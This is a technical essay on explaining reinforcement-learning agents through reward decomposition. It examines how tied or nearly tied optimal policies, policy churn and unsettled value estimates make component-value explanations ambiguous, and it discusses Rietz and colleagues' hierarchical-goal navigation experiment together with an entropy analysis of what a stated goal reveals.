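Finer components can help. If the designer split navigation into distance driven on the left road and distance driven on the right road, the two roads would have the values (−7, 0) and (0, −7), and the components would still add up to the original reward. But the designer would have to anticipate this tie, and a large task may contain thousands of ties.

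### A component value is a weighted count of visits

The general reason for the ambiguity is that a component value compresses the agent's whole future into one number. The *occupancy* of a policy is the expected discounted number of future visits to each state and action. After taking $a$ in $s$, the occupancy of a later state $x$ and action $u$ is

$$\rho^{\pi}_{s,a}(x,u) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, \mathbf{1}\{s_{t+k}=x,\ a_{t+k}=u\} \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right],$$

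where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the agent is in $x$ and takes $u$ at that step, and 0 otherwise. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, write the Q-value as a sum of such visits, each weighted by its reward. The same works for each component. If $R_c(x,u)$ is the expected reward of type $c$ for taking $u$ in $x$, then

$$Q_c^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{x,u} \rho^{\pi}_{s,a}(x,u)\, R_c(x,u).$$

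A grid of 25 cells with four actions in each has 100 occupancies. Two component values give only two equations for these 100 unknowns, so many different futures fit the same pair of bars. Visits to cells that give no reward don't affect the bars.

A reader who knows the environment can rule out most of these futures, because the vehicle can't jump between roads and an optimal policy only takes actions with the highest value. Only the agent's choice at each tie remains unknown. A state with $m$ tied actions leaves $m-1$ unknown probabilities, because the $m$ probabilities add up to 1. The fork therefore leaves two unknowns: how often the vehicle takes the near road and how often it takes the far left one. Two components give only one useful equation, because the reader already knows their sum. This equation determines $p$ but not how the agent chooses between left and right.

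By this count, $n$ components can determine at most $n-1$ unknown probabilities. An agent that always makes the same choice can be easier to interpret, because if each road has a different obstacle penalty, a reader can identify the agent's road from a single number. But this requires accurate values, and it still fails for roads with equal penalties.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Yau, Russell and Hadfield wanted to explain an agent by its *intended outcome*, meaning the states it expects to reach after an action. They prove in Theorem 1 that when a task has several optimal policies, a post-hoc method, which starts from the Q-values of a trained agent, can't recover this outcome. They conclude that the agent has to collect extra information while it learns.

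The proof is a counterexample that uses a chain of states. Suppose a corridor has ten sections, and in each section the agent can take an upper or a lower passage to the next one. The agent loses 2 points in either passage. All $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes through the corridor are then optimal, and the table of Q-values is the same for each.

The component values only partly narrow down which route the agent will take. Suppose the agent loses 1 navigation point and 1 obstacle point in each upper passage, and 2 navigation points in each lower one. If the obstacle component at the entrance is −4, the agent will take the upper passage four times, but 210 of the 1,024 possible routes do that. With a discount factor of 0.9, an upper passage would add a slightly different penalty in each section, so an exact value would in principle identify the route. But the obstacle values of all the routes would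 lie between 0 and about −6.5, on average less than a hundredth of a point apart, and a neural network is unlikely to learn a value that accurately.

The NeurIPS referees of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) disagreed about how much Theorem 1 shows. One found the proofs easy to follow and apparently correct. Another called the theorem straightforward but possibly profound in its implications. A third objected that a single counterexample shows only that the outcome can't always be recovered, not that it can never be recovered when a task has several optimal policies.

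The objection is right, but it affects only the stronger reading of the theorem. The paper's abstract states that *general* methods of this kind are impossible. One counterexample is enough to refute a method that is supposed to work for every task, but it doesn't prove that the method fails in every task with ties. For example, if a lift has two buttons for the same floor, pressing either one is optimal, so the task has at least two optimal policies. The lift passes through the same floors either way, and anyone who knows how it works can predict where it will go.

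The theorem also depends on the method using only the Q-values. Suppose the vehicle's program lists the near road first and always takes the first of several tied actions. Someone who knows this rule and has the Q-values and a model of the environment can work out the vehicle's entire route. If the environment is random, or the program breaks ties at random with known probabilities, they can work out the probability of each possible route.

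The model of the environment matters even in a task without ties, because a table of Q-values shows which action the agent prefers in each state but not which state that action leads to.

The referee who objected to the proof also asked what intended outcomes add to running the trained policy forward in a simulator, which the referee called "a pretty easy thing to do". Yau, Russell and Hadfield replied by stressing cases where the agent's implicit model of the world is wrong, so that a simulation shows what will happen but not what the agent expected. The referee thought this was probably a real problem but wanted more experiments to show that it matters in realistic settings. A simulation is enough to predict which tied action an agent will take, provided it uses the agent's own tie-breaking rule.

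### Ties and the convergence of drQ

According to the convergence theorem for drQ, the component values converge to those of "the optimal policy" $\pi^*$, but when several policies are optimal, the theorem doesn't specify which one $\pi^*$ is.

Juozapaitis and colleagues only sketch the proof in their workshop paper and refer to a longer version for the rest. The proof requires the learned totals to become accurate enough to determine the greedy action in every state. When actions tie exactly, greater accuracy can't do this, because any remaining error, however small, decides which of them has the highest learned total.

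*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) gives a full proof of a related theorem, which shows exactly where ties cause problems. The paper extends the approach from rewards to arbitrary features of the future, such as energy use or time spent in a region. The agent predicts how much of each feature will follow an action and computes its Q-values from these predictions. Like drQ, it makes the predictions for its own greedy policy.

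The proof first shows that the value of the greedy policy $\hat{\pi}$ gets arbitrarily close to the optimal value. It then defines $\delta$ as the smallest non-zero gap between the optimal value of a state and its value under any worse policy. Once the loss of $\hat{\pi}$ is small enough compared with $\delta$, the proof concludes that $\hat{\pi} = \pi^*$. If several policies are optimal, this argument shows only that $\hat{\pi}$ is one of them. The next step assumes that $\hat{\pi}$ stays equal to $\pi^*$ from some point on, so that the agent is evaluating a fixed policy. With several optimal policies, $\hat{\pi}$ could keep switching between them forever. The agent would still perform optimally, but its predictions might never settle.

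Neither the sketch nor the full proof considers ties, so we have to infer what drQ does at a tie from its update rule. Suppose the vehicle at the fork starts with all its estimates at zero and uses a learning rate of $1/(n+1)$ for the $n$-th update of an estimate, which meets the conditions of the theorem. Each time the vehicle takes a road, the total for that road falls closer to −7, so the road it has taken least often has the highest total and becomes the greedy choice. The vehicle eventually rotates through all three roads, and the component values of $a$ converge to their average across the three roads, (−6, −1).

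These are the correct values for an optimal policy that picks a road at random. But after training, the estimates stop changing and the vehicle takes the same road every time. Its obstacle penalty is then either 3 or 0, while the bar shows 1. The argument for drQ was that its values describe the policy the agent follows after training, but when actions tie, this can fail even with tabular values and no noise.

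Random rewards can even prevent a component from converging. Suppose there are only two roads, one near and one far, whose rewards vary from trip to trip but have the same average total, and the vehicle explores both equally often. The road with the better record so far then changes like the leader in an endless coin-tossing game. The lead keeps changing, but at ever longer intervals, and the fraction of time that one road has been ahead never settles. The obstacle component of $a$ depends on this fraction, so it need not converge, although the total does.

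The theorem would hold if the program treated all totals within a small margin of the highest as tied, and always took the first of these actions on its list. If the margin is smaller than the smallest real gap between a best action and a worse one, the greedy action in every state stops changing once the totals are accurate enough. The components then converge to the values of that one policy. Alternatively, a developer could freeze the policy after training and learn its component values from scratch. Either method makes the bars correct for the road the vehicle takes, but a reader who sees (+2, 0) still cannot tell which of the two far roads that is.

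### Near-ties in neural networks

Exact ties are common in simple tasks. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) points out that in Catch, a toy game small enough to solve exactly, the optimal policy has ties in most states. Exact ties may be rare in larger tasks with irregular rewards, but learned values contain errors, so actions whose values differ by less than the error are still tied for practical purposes.

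Suppose the near road's obstacle penalty is 3.01 instead of 3. The road's total is then −7.01, so only the far roads are optimal. An agent that takes the near road by mistake loses only 0.01 points, but its obstacle bar changes from 0 to −3.01. A tiny error in the totals can therefore produce a very different explanation, and tests of the agent's performance are unlikely to reveal the error.

Agents that store their values in a table can detect very small differences. When Vamplew and colleagues lowered one number in the reward for one of their two tied options by 0.0001, the agent found the single best policy in almost all trials. Neural networks are much less steady. Schaul and colleagues studied two standard agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, during training on 15 Atari games. They compared each network with a copy one update older, on states drawn from the agent's stored experience. A single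 update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2.

Schaul and colleagues found that it takes about one update to change the greedy action in 10% of states, which amounts to about a million changes per state over a typical training run of ten million updates. They call this rapid switching *policy churn*. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. Policy churn continues after the agent has stopped improving. In the game Pong, where the final policy is arguably optimal, about 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update.

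Schaul and colleagues explain that an agent can still perform well despite this because many policies can have the same value in every state, for instance when it can go up and then left or left and then up. But exact equivalence explains only part of the churn, since most switches in their experiments were between actions with different effects. They think the main cause is noisy learning in a network where each update can change the values of all states.

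Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, put this mechanism into a formula. When the network learns from a state $s$ and action $a$, its value for some other pair $\bar{s}, \bar{a}$ changes by approximately

$$\alpha\, \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(\bar{s},\bar{a})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)\; \delta_\theta(s,a),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta_\theta$ is the error that the update corrects. The product of the two gradients measures how far the two values depend on the same weights. In a table it is zero for different entries, but in a neural network it usually isn't. Tang and Berseth argue that the effect feeds on itself. Unintended changes in value alter the greedy actions, which bias later updates, and these cause further unintended changes.

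Both studies measured agents that learn a single total, so their figures show how often the greedy action switches but not how far component bars would move. The drQ rule suggests that the bars could move a lot. In the example with the penalty of 3.01, a switch at the fork changes the target for the total by 0.01 and the target for the obstacle component by 3.01. The neural-network version of drQ takes its greedy action from an older copy of the network that it refreshes periodically. This keeps the targets steady between refreshes, but each refresh can change the greedy action in many states at once.

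The accurate component values that Juozapaitis and colleagues found in Cliffworld give little reassurance here, because the networks were linear, with a separate input for each grid cell, and so behaved almost like tables. Schaul and colleagues found that churn drops dramatically in linear networks. In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used a network with a hidden layer, but they had no exact component values to compare with its estimates.

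Tang and Berseth reduce churn by penalizing changes in the network's output on a separate batch of data, which made learning steadier and more effective in their tests. Schaul and colleagues found much less churn with Advantage Learning, which widens the gap between the best action and the rest by artificially lowering the values of the rest. But Advantage Learning would suit reward decomposition badly, because an RDX needs the true value of the rejected action. Neither method helps a reader tell which of several equally good actions the agent has settled on.

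### Identical behaviour, different explanations

Tied policies can behave differently but have the same explanation, or behave identically but have different explanations. The second case is like what statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*, in which several models make the same predictions but rely on different features of the data. Gross and colleagues extended the idea to agents that make a series of decisions.

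Gross and colleagues used a simulated taxi that has to complete five trips without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy with Storm, a program that analyses probabilistic systems exactly, and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, using the same data but different random starting weights. To check whether the networks behaved identically, they constructed the complete set of states that each network could reach, with the probability of every transition, and compared these. Comparing success rates would not have proved identical behaviour, because chance affects every run. The networks fell into ten groups, and the largest contained 82 policies that behaved identically and always completed the five trips.

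The policies in this group differed in which inputs mattered most. Gross and colleagues measured this with saliency, which estimates how strongly a small change in each input would affect the network's output. In the rankings they list, a marker for whether the task is finished always came first, followed by the fuel level in some policies and one of the taxi's two coordinates in others. A heat map of important inputs would therefore explain the same drive differently depending on the network. Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations are *underdetermined* in such cases, and that it is unclear which one to trust.

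Reward decomposition largely avoids this problem. Policies that visit the same states and take the same actions have the same occupancy, so they have the same component values for every action they take, even if their networks differ internally. The taxis learned by imitation and received no rewards, but the occupancy formula shows that this would hold for them if they had.

This doesn't extend to the actions they reject. The value of a rejected action depends on what the agent would do afterwards, possibly in states it never normally reaches, and the comparison by Gross and colleagues covered only reachable states. Their second experiment shows that policies can behave differently outside those states. They tested five policies that behaved identically over five trips on a larger number of trips. With seven trips, one policy always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one 18%, and two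 never did. An RDX compares the chosen action with a rejected one, so two agents that have never behaved differently could still have different reward bars.

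## A navigation experiment, without and with a stated goal

To deal with the ambiguity that ties cause, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, proposed showing people where the agent is currently heading, next to the component values for its next step. Other researchers had already used an agent's intermediate targets as explanations on their own. Rietz and colleagues cite Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, whose agent has a higher-level policy that sets readable sub-goals for a lower-level one, and Shu, Xiong and Socher, who labelled each of an agent's sub-policies in ordinary language. Rietz and colleagues' new idea was to use the target as context for a second explanation, the component values. In their test task, as in the corridor robot's, an agent has to visit two places in either order, but this time there is an obstacle.

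### The arena and its two rewards

The agent moves around a simulated 12 m by 12 m arena in steps of 0.25 m north, south, east or west. One target lies to the left and the other to the right, and an obstacle mainly affects trips to the left. A visit counts once the agent comes within 0.4 m of a target, and the episode ends when the agent has visited both or runs out of time.

The state consists of ten numbers. Eight are the coordinates of the agent $a$, the obstacle $o$, the left target $l$ and the right target $r$. The other two, $i$ and $j$, switch from 0 to 1 when the agent visits the left and the right target. The reward has two components, and the first is for navigation:

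$$R_0 = -10 - (1-i)\,\lVert a-l\rVert - (1-j)\,\lVert a-r\rVert$$

On every step the agent loses 10 points, plus one point for each metre between it and any target it has not yet visited. The constant 10 makes it worth finishing quickly. It also keeps the navigation component in proportion to the second component, which penalises the agent for being near the obstacle:

$$R_1 = -\frac{20}{2\pi\sigma^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a-o\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

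This is a bell-shaped penalty, largest at the obstacle's centre, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it fades with distance. The paper gives no value for $\sigma$. If it were 1 m, the penalty per step would be 3.2 points at the obstacle's centre, 1.9 points 1 m away and 0.4 points 2 m away.

Suppose the targets lie 4 m to the left and 4 m to the right of the centre. Anywhere on the straight line between them, the agent's distances to the two targets add up to 8 m, so it loses 18 points per step whichever way it moves. Progress in one direction starts to improve the immediate reward only after the first visit, when one of the distances drops out of the reward formula.

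### The flat agent at the centre

Rietz and colleagues first trained a flat agent, which has a single controller and no explicit goals. They used drQ, which learns both component values for the policy with the best total, and trained the agent until its running success rate reached 100%. Then they placed it at the exact centre of the arena, before it had visited either target. Its values only slightly favoured driving east over west, and the obstacle component was very low for every action.

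Rietz and colleagues offer two readings of these bars. The agent may be about to drive east to the right target, which would explain why the obstacle hardly matters. Or it may take one step east, away from the obstacle, and then turn round and drive to the left target. In that case the obstacle ought to matter more, but an observer who sees only the bars can't know how large they should be. They conclude that the observer can't tell whether to intervene.

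They regard the slight preference for east as consistent with symmetry, because an optimal policy should have no clear preference between two equally distant targets. But their rewards slightly favour visiting the right target first. The two routes are equally long, apart from detours around the obstacle. An agent that goes left first passes the obstacle on its way to the left target and again on its way back across the arena, while an agent that goes right first passes it only once, and later. The order of visits is therefore only a near-tie, so the arena isn't a clean example of a task with several optimal policies. This doesn't undermine the experiment, because near-ties also make learned explanations ambiguous.

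The small gap between the Q-values for east and west doesn't show how near the tie is, either. The Q-value of a step west assumes that the agent acts well afterwards, and it can turn round. With the targets 4 m away, turning round adds two steps and a penalty of 36 points, compared with a total penalty of about 730 points for the whole trip without discounting. The Q-values for east and west would therefore differ by only about 5% even if the agent clearly preferred the right target.

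Rietz and colleagues then changed one number in the state, $j$, to 1, as if the agent had already visited the right target. The obstacle penalties became noticeably larger. The navigation penalties shrank because the distance to the right target no longer counted and the remaining trip was shorter. The agent now preferred to go south. An observer who assumes the agent behaves optimally knows that it will end up at the left target, but according to Rietz and colleagues still can't tell from the bars why the agent prefers south to north or west.

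This objection is partly due to the choice of chart. The paper shows the component values of each action for both agents, but it shows the RDX, the difference between two actions in each component, only for the hierarchical agent. For the flat agent, an RDX of south against west would have shown how many obstacle points the agent expected to save by going south first. The edited state also leaves only one target to visit, so any remaining uncertainty is about the route, not the destination.

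### What discounting should do to the obstacle values

Driving to the right target first doesn't fully explain the low obstacle values in the bars, because the agent has to visit the left target afterwards and will pass the obstacle then. A component value covers the whole episode, so it should include this later penalty, reduced only by discounting.

The edited state makes it possible to estimate the reduction, because it is the state the agent would be in if it had visited the right target and returned to the centre. If the trip to the right and back takes $n$ steps and costs almost no obstacle points, then

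$$Q_{\text{obs}}(\text{centre, neither visited, east}) \approx \gamma^{n}\, V_{\text{obs}}(\text{centre, right visited}),$$

where $V_{\text{obs}}$ is the obstacle value of the action the agent prefers in the edited state. With the targets 4 m away, the trip takes 32 steps. A discount factor of 0.99 would then leave 72% of the later penalty in the original bars. A factor of 0.95 would leave 19%, and a factor of 0.9 only 3%.

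Rietz and colleagues don't report their discount factor, but they based their hierarchical agent on a method from *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016), which used 0.99. With that value, the obstacle bars in the original state should be almost three quarters as large as in the edited one. That is hard to reconcile with the description of the first as very low and the second as noticeably higher. Either the discount factor was smaller, or the network's obstacle values were inaccurate. The study's public code repository includes a trained agent, its training settings and a script that records Q-values during test runs, so readers could settle the question.

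The second reading, in which the agent turns left after one step, fits the low values even less well. The agent would reach the obstacle almost immediately and pass it again on the way to the right target, so its obstacle bar should be about as large as in the edited state, or larger. An expert who trusted the learned values and could compare them with those in the edited state could therefore infer that the agent was going right first. This inference is possible only because the obstacle affects one side. Without the obstacle, the two orders would have identical component values and the expert would have to guess.

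Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary observer can't edit the state of a real robot. In a simulator, the observer could let the agent continue and watch where it goes. But Rietz and colleagues are concerned with safety-critical machines, where someone has to decide whether to intervene before the machine moves.

### Adding a controller that sets goals

The hierarchical agent follows h-DQN, a design by Kulkarni and colleagues. It has two parts, each with its own neural network for estimating Q-values. The *meta-controller* receives the state and picks a goal. The lower-level controller, which Rietz and colleagues call the *atomic-controller*, receives the state and the goal and picks single actions until it reaches the goal or the episode ends. Then the meta-controller picks the next goal. The meta-controller learns from the task's rewards, while the atomic-controller learns from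 separate *intrinsic* rewards for reaching its current goal.

Kulkarni and colleagues designed h-DQN to improve exploration in tasks where rewards are rare. In one test, they used a chain of six states in which the agent earns 1 point if it visits the far end before returning to the start, and 0.01 if it doesn't. A move toward the far end succeeds only half the time. Ordinary Q-learning converged to a score of 0.01, while an agent that could set any state as its goal averaged about 0.13. They also tested h-DQN on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of moves to fetch a key before earning anything. A standard deep Q-network scored 0. The h-DQN agent learned to fetch the key and open a door, for about 400 points per episode.

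Kulkarni and colleagues did not address explanation, but their design leaves a readable record of what the agent is trying to reach. The goal is an explicit input to the lower-level controller and stays the same until the controller reaches it or the episode ends. They list the ability to interrupt a goal partway as a missing feature, but its absence helps an observer, because a displayed goal would be a less reliable guide to the agent's next steps if the agent could drop it at any moment.

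In the arena, the meta-controller picks one of 121 points on an 11 by 11 grid. The atomic-controller receives the point's two coordinates $g$ along with the ten numbers of the original state. The obstacle component stays the same, but the navigation component now depends only on the distance to the goal:

$$R_0^a = -10 - \lVert a-g\rVert$$

The atomic-controller learns a value $Q^a_c(s,a;g)$ for each component $c$ and goal $g$, and takes the action with the highest value summed over components. Rietz and colleagues compare the goal, which stays fixed during each run of the atomic-controller, to an index that selects one of many drQ policies. Like Kulkarni and colleagues, they first trained the atomic-controller on random goals, so that it could already reach many points before the meta-controller began learning which ones to choose.

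The meta-controller has its own rewards:

| Outcome of a run | Reward |
|---|---|
| The agent fails to reach the goal | −10 |
| The agent reaches the goal | −4 |
| The agent visits a target for the first time | +2 |
| The agent has visited both targets | +10 |

The printed formula is ambiguous about the reward when a run meets two of these conditions, as when the chosen goal lies at a target. Even so, it penalizes every run that doesn't reach a target, so the meta-controller should get to both targets with few goals. The largest penalty is for choosing a goal that the atomic-controller can't reach. The atomic-controller has to reach each goal within 10 steps, so an observer can learn at most about 2.5 m of the agent's route from a goal.

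These rewards also limit what the experiment can explain. The general framework allows the meta-controller to have component values of its own, which could explain why it chose one goal over another, but in the experiment its reward is a single number. An observer can see that the agent is heading for a point on the left and why it takes each step toward it, but not why it chose that point. The meta-controller's reward also doesn't depend directly on the obstacle, which affects the choice of goals only by making some of them harder to reach in 10 steps.

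Rietz and colleagues state that drQ's convergence guarantee applies directly to their method because each goal selects one drQ policy. But the guarantee doesn't cover their agent, which uses neural networks and continuous coordinates. They also warn that the atomic-controller still receives information it doesn't need, such as which targets it has visited, and that this information could influence its values alongside the goal.

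### The same step under two goals

Rietz and colleagues then compared two states that differed only in the goal. In the first, the obstacle lay between the agent and its goal. South had the highest value, and the RDX showed that this was due to the obstacle component. Going south didn't bring the agent closer to its goal, but it avoided the larger penalties for driving nearer to the obstacle. In the second, the goal lay on the other side, away from the obstacle, and east had the highest value. South still had an advantage over east in the obstacle component, but its disadvantage in navigation was larger.

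In the first state, an observer needs both the goal and the bars to understand the step south as the start of a detour. Someone who knew only the goal would expect the agent to drive toward it and might think the step south was a mistake. The bars alone would show that the agent was avoiding obstacle penalties, but not where it was trying to go.

The most surprising number is the obstacle value of the step east. It was ten times larger when the goal lay beyond the obstacle than when it lay on the other side, although the step takes the agent to exactly the same place. Both values can be correct, because a Q-value includes everything that happens after the step. If $s'$ is the position after the step east and $\pi_g$ is the atomic-controller's policy for goal $g$, then

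$$Q_{\text{obs}}(s,\text{east};g) = R_1(s') + \gamma\, Q_{\text{obs}}\big(s',\pi_g(s');g\big).$$

The first term is the penalty at the new position, which is the same for both goals. The second is the penalty over the rest of the route to the goal. Suppose the agent loses 0.5 points on arriving at $s'$. If its goal is to the right, it keeps moving away from the obstacle and might lose another 0.5, for a total of 1. If its goal is to the left, it has to turn around and pass the obstacle, and might lose another 9.5, for a total of 10.

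The larger value describes a trip that the agent won't make. When the goal is beyond the obstacle, the agent goes south, so the bar for east shows what would happen if it took one step the wrong way and then headed for its goal. A reader who isn't told the goal could easily take the two bars for contradictory estimates of the danger in the same place. The tenfold difference is therefore the best evidence in the study that a component value can be misleading unless the reader knows which policy it describes.

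A reader who knows the goal can also predict roughly what the bars should look like. The obstacle component should affect the choice of action if the obstacle stands between the agent and its goal, and should matter little if the agent is driving the other way. A reader who sees the opposite has reason to suspect a fault.

But the atomic-controller's values cover only the run toward the current goal, while the flat agent's cover the whole episode. When the goal is on the right, the low obstacle bar is easy to interpret because it leaves out the later trip past the obstacle. The hierarchical explanation is clearer partly because it covers less of the future. An observer can't tell from the current goal and its bars whether the agent will come near the obstacle at any point in the episode.

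### Values that keep changing after the agent succeeds

Rietz and colleagues also recorded the atomic-controller's obstacle values in six states during training. These values kept changing drastically long after the meta-controller's success rate had approached 100%. Stopping training as soon as the agent succeeded reliably could therefore have produced a very unexpected explanation, and stopping slightly later could have produced a different one.

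They attribute this to the well-known fact that policies settle before value functions in reinforcement learning. They cite *Dynamic Programming*, the fourth chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. In one of its examples, an algorithm repeatedly updates the value of every state under a random policy. The greedy policy stops changing after three rounds of updates, while the values keep changing. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes the same pattern in value iteration, a standard method for computing optimal values. The greedy policy is guaranteed to become optimal after a finite number of steps, in practice often long before the values converge.

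The reason is that choosing the best action requires only ranking the actions correctly, not getting every value right. Lee (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, works out how this happens in Q-value iteration, which uses a known model of the environment to update all Q-values at once. Adding the same constant to every Q-value doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't affect the policy. Let $\bar{\Delta}$ be the smallest gap, in any state, between the value of the best action and that of a non-optimal action. If every Q-value differs from its correct value by the same constant, give or take less than $\bar{\Delta}/2$, the greedy policy is optimal. Each further update shrinks the remaining deviations by at least the factor $\gamma$, so the policy stays optimal.

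Each update shrinks the shared error only by the factor $\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.99, a shared error of 50 points is still about 18 points after 100 updates, although it never affects what the agent does. Lee shows that the other errors can shrink faster if, roughly speaking, the agent's later states soon stop depending on where it started. In that case, the agent learns which actions to choose long before it learns their values accurately.

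An error shared by two actions cancels in the RDX that compares them, so it would do little harm to the explanation, but component values can also have errors that don't cancel. Suppose an action's navigation value is 3 points too high and its obstacle value is 3 points too low. The total is correct, so the agent still acts correctly and even a 100% success rate can't reveal the errors, but an RDX that compares this action with an accurately valued one is wrong by 3 points in both bars.

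Lee's theorem guarantees that the greedy action in each state will be one of the best, but it doesn't rule out switching between tied actions, which can keep the component values changing.

It is even harder to tell when a neural network's policy has settled. Schaul and colleagues found that in simple tasks solved with tables, classical methods changed the greedy action only about once per state over the whole computation, whereas policy churn in their deep networks continued after performance had levelled off. A stable success rate is therefore weak evidence that a network's policy has stopped changing. Rietz and colleagues plotted the success rate of the meta-controller against the values of the atomic-controller. The meta-controller can't succeed unless the atomic-controller reaches its goals, but the atomic-controller's route to those goals, and with it the obstacle values, might still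 have been changing.

Rietz and colleagues conclude more broadly that value functions are poor candidates for explanations because they describe an unknown policy. A very small obstacle bar, for example, could mean that the agent has learned to avoid the obstacle perfectly or that it hasn't yet learned about the penalty. Readers can rule out the second possibility only by assuming that the agent is optimal. Even then, they can't check the bars because they don't know the correct values for an optimal policy.

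Displaying a goal doesn't solve this problem, and Rietz and colleagues say they didn't intend it to. They suggest it may help a little, because the best way to reach a nearby point is often clearer than the best way to complete a whole task. However, the volatile values they recorded came from the atomic-controller, which already had these short runs and explicit goals.

### Whether the context is "strictly necessary"

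Rietz and colleagues conclude that hierarchical goals, "or other context-like mechanisms", are a strictly necessary extension of one-step explanations when a task has several different optimal policies. The quoted phrase makes the claim much easier to defend. If the bars don't show which of several futures the agent will choose, an observer who needs to know must get that information from something else, which could equally be a hierarchical goal, a simulation or a planned route drawn on a map. Saulières lists five other works that combine reward decomposition with a second method of explanation.

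Even with this qualification, the claim is too strong for some tasks. If two buttons in a lift go to the same floor, an observer can predict where the lift will go without extra context. In the arena, the obstacle values give some information about which target comes first. An observer needs extra context when tied policies lead to futures that differ in a way the observer cares about and the bars don't show the difference.

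Later work from the same group in Hamburg avoided part of the problem without adding a separate goal. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue against explaining a robot arm's small movements, because when several objects lie to the left of the gripper, "move left" could begin a movement toward any of them. In their system, each action is a complete operation at a chosen point in the camera image, such as picking up whatever is there, so the action itself identifies the target. The simulated arm learned separate values for an object's shape and colour and made the best available choice about 91% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward. In one example, it chose a blue cube over a red one because the blue cube's advantage of 0.54 in colour outweighed its disadvantage of 0.23 in shape.

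This counts against the need for a hierarchical goal, though one could also call an action that names its target a "context-like mechanism". Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity returns when several identical objects are equally good choices, and they then accept whichever one the agent picks. An observer who is shown the chosen object knows what the arm will do now, but not which object it will pick up next.

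The evidence for the stronger claim comes from one small arena that Rietz and colleagues designed. They chose the reward components and the grid of goals by hand, and they acknowledge that what a goal reveals depends on this choice. A grid of positions shows where the agent is going. A different set of goals might show which object it is targeting or how fast it plans to move, but would be of little help to someone who needed to know its route. The researchers expect hierarchical goals to help with other explanation methods, such as heat maps of the pedestrians a self-driving car takes into account, but tested only reward decomposition.

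The two agents also receive different rewards, which makes the comparison between them less direct. The flat agent receives navigation rewards for approaching both targets, while the hierarchical agent's atomic-controller receives them for approaching a grid point. The agents may therefore follow different routes, and their component values measure different things. The experiment shows that an agent built with explicit goals can have clearer explanations. It doesn't show how to clarify the explanations of an existing flat agent, which has no goal to display. Its developers would have to replace it with a new agent, whose choices might differ.

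Rietz and colleagues judged interpretability by reading the charts themselves, and they already knew the arena, the rewards and the goals. They define interpretability in terms of prediction but did not ask anyone to make predictions, and they name a user study as the most important next step. Such a study would need a group that sees the goal without the component values, because a person who knows where the agent is heading can already predict much of what it will do. Only a comparison with that group would show whether the component values improve those predictions.

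## How much of the agent's future a known goal fixes

In a small task, anyone can calculate how much a stated goal helps with prediction, without running a user study. A common measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions a person would have to ask to find out what happens. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

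A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a coin toss has 1 bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits.

### Twenty equally good paths

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on an open grid and moves one cell north, south, east or west at a time. It has to visit the cells (−3, 2) and (3, 2) in either order, and it loses 1 point per step until it has visited both. Each target is 5 steps from the start and 6 steps from the other target, so the shortest trip takes 11 steps.

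The agent can reach the right-hand target by taking three steps east and two steps north in any order, which gives 10 routes. From there, only one shortest route crosses to the left-hand target. Another 10 paths visit the left-hand target first, so the task has 20 optimal paths. Each path loses 11 points, and because there is only one kind of reward, decomposing it gives no further information.

A reader who knows that the agent is optimal, and considers the 20 paths equally likely, faces $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits of uncertainty about the path. Six of the paths begin with a step east, six with a step west and eight with a step north, so the uncertainty about the next action is 1.57 bits. If the reader then learns that the agent is going to the right target first, ten paths remain, six of which begin east and four north. The uncertainty falls to 3.32 bits for the path and 0.97 bits for the next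 action.

Naming the target removes exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about the path because the reader had two equally likely targets to choose from. More generally, if the path determines the goal, then

$$H(\text{path} \mid \text{goal}) = H(\text{path}) - H(\text{goal}),$$

so a goal can't remove more uncertainty than there was about the goal itself.

These figures measure the reader's uncertainty, not randomness in the agent. A program that breaks ties by taking the first tied action on its list follows the same path every time, but a reader who doesn't know the list still has 4.32 bits of uncertainty about the path. The figures also depend on all paths being equally likely. If the agent chose at random among the tied actions in each cell, some paths would be more likely than others and the uncertainty would be 4.22 bits. Knowing the target would still remove 1 bit.

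### Nearby goals and distant goals

A higher-level controller could also give the agent a waypoint instead of a target. The table compares several goals, assuming the reader knows the agent's whole trip will be optimal.

| Stated goal | Steps to reach it | Optimal paths left | Path (bits) | Next action (bits) | First target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 4.32 | 1.57 | Unknown |
| (3, 2), the right target | 5 | 10 | 3.32 | 0.97 | Right |
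| (0, 1) | 1 | 8 | 3.00 | 0 | Unknown |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | Unknown |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Right |

Only one of the 20 paths passes through the waypoint at (3, 0). The reader can work out the rest of that path from the waypoint, but only by assuming that the higher-level controller chooses waypoints on optimal paths. Without this assumption, the waypoint fixes only the three steps east. The agent might then turn round and head for the left target.

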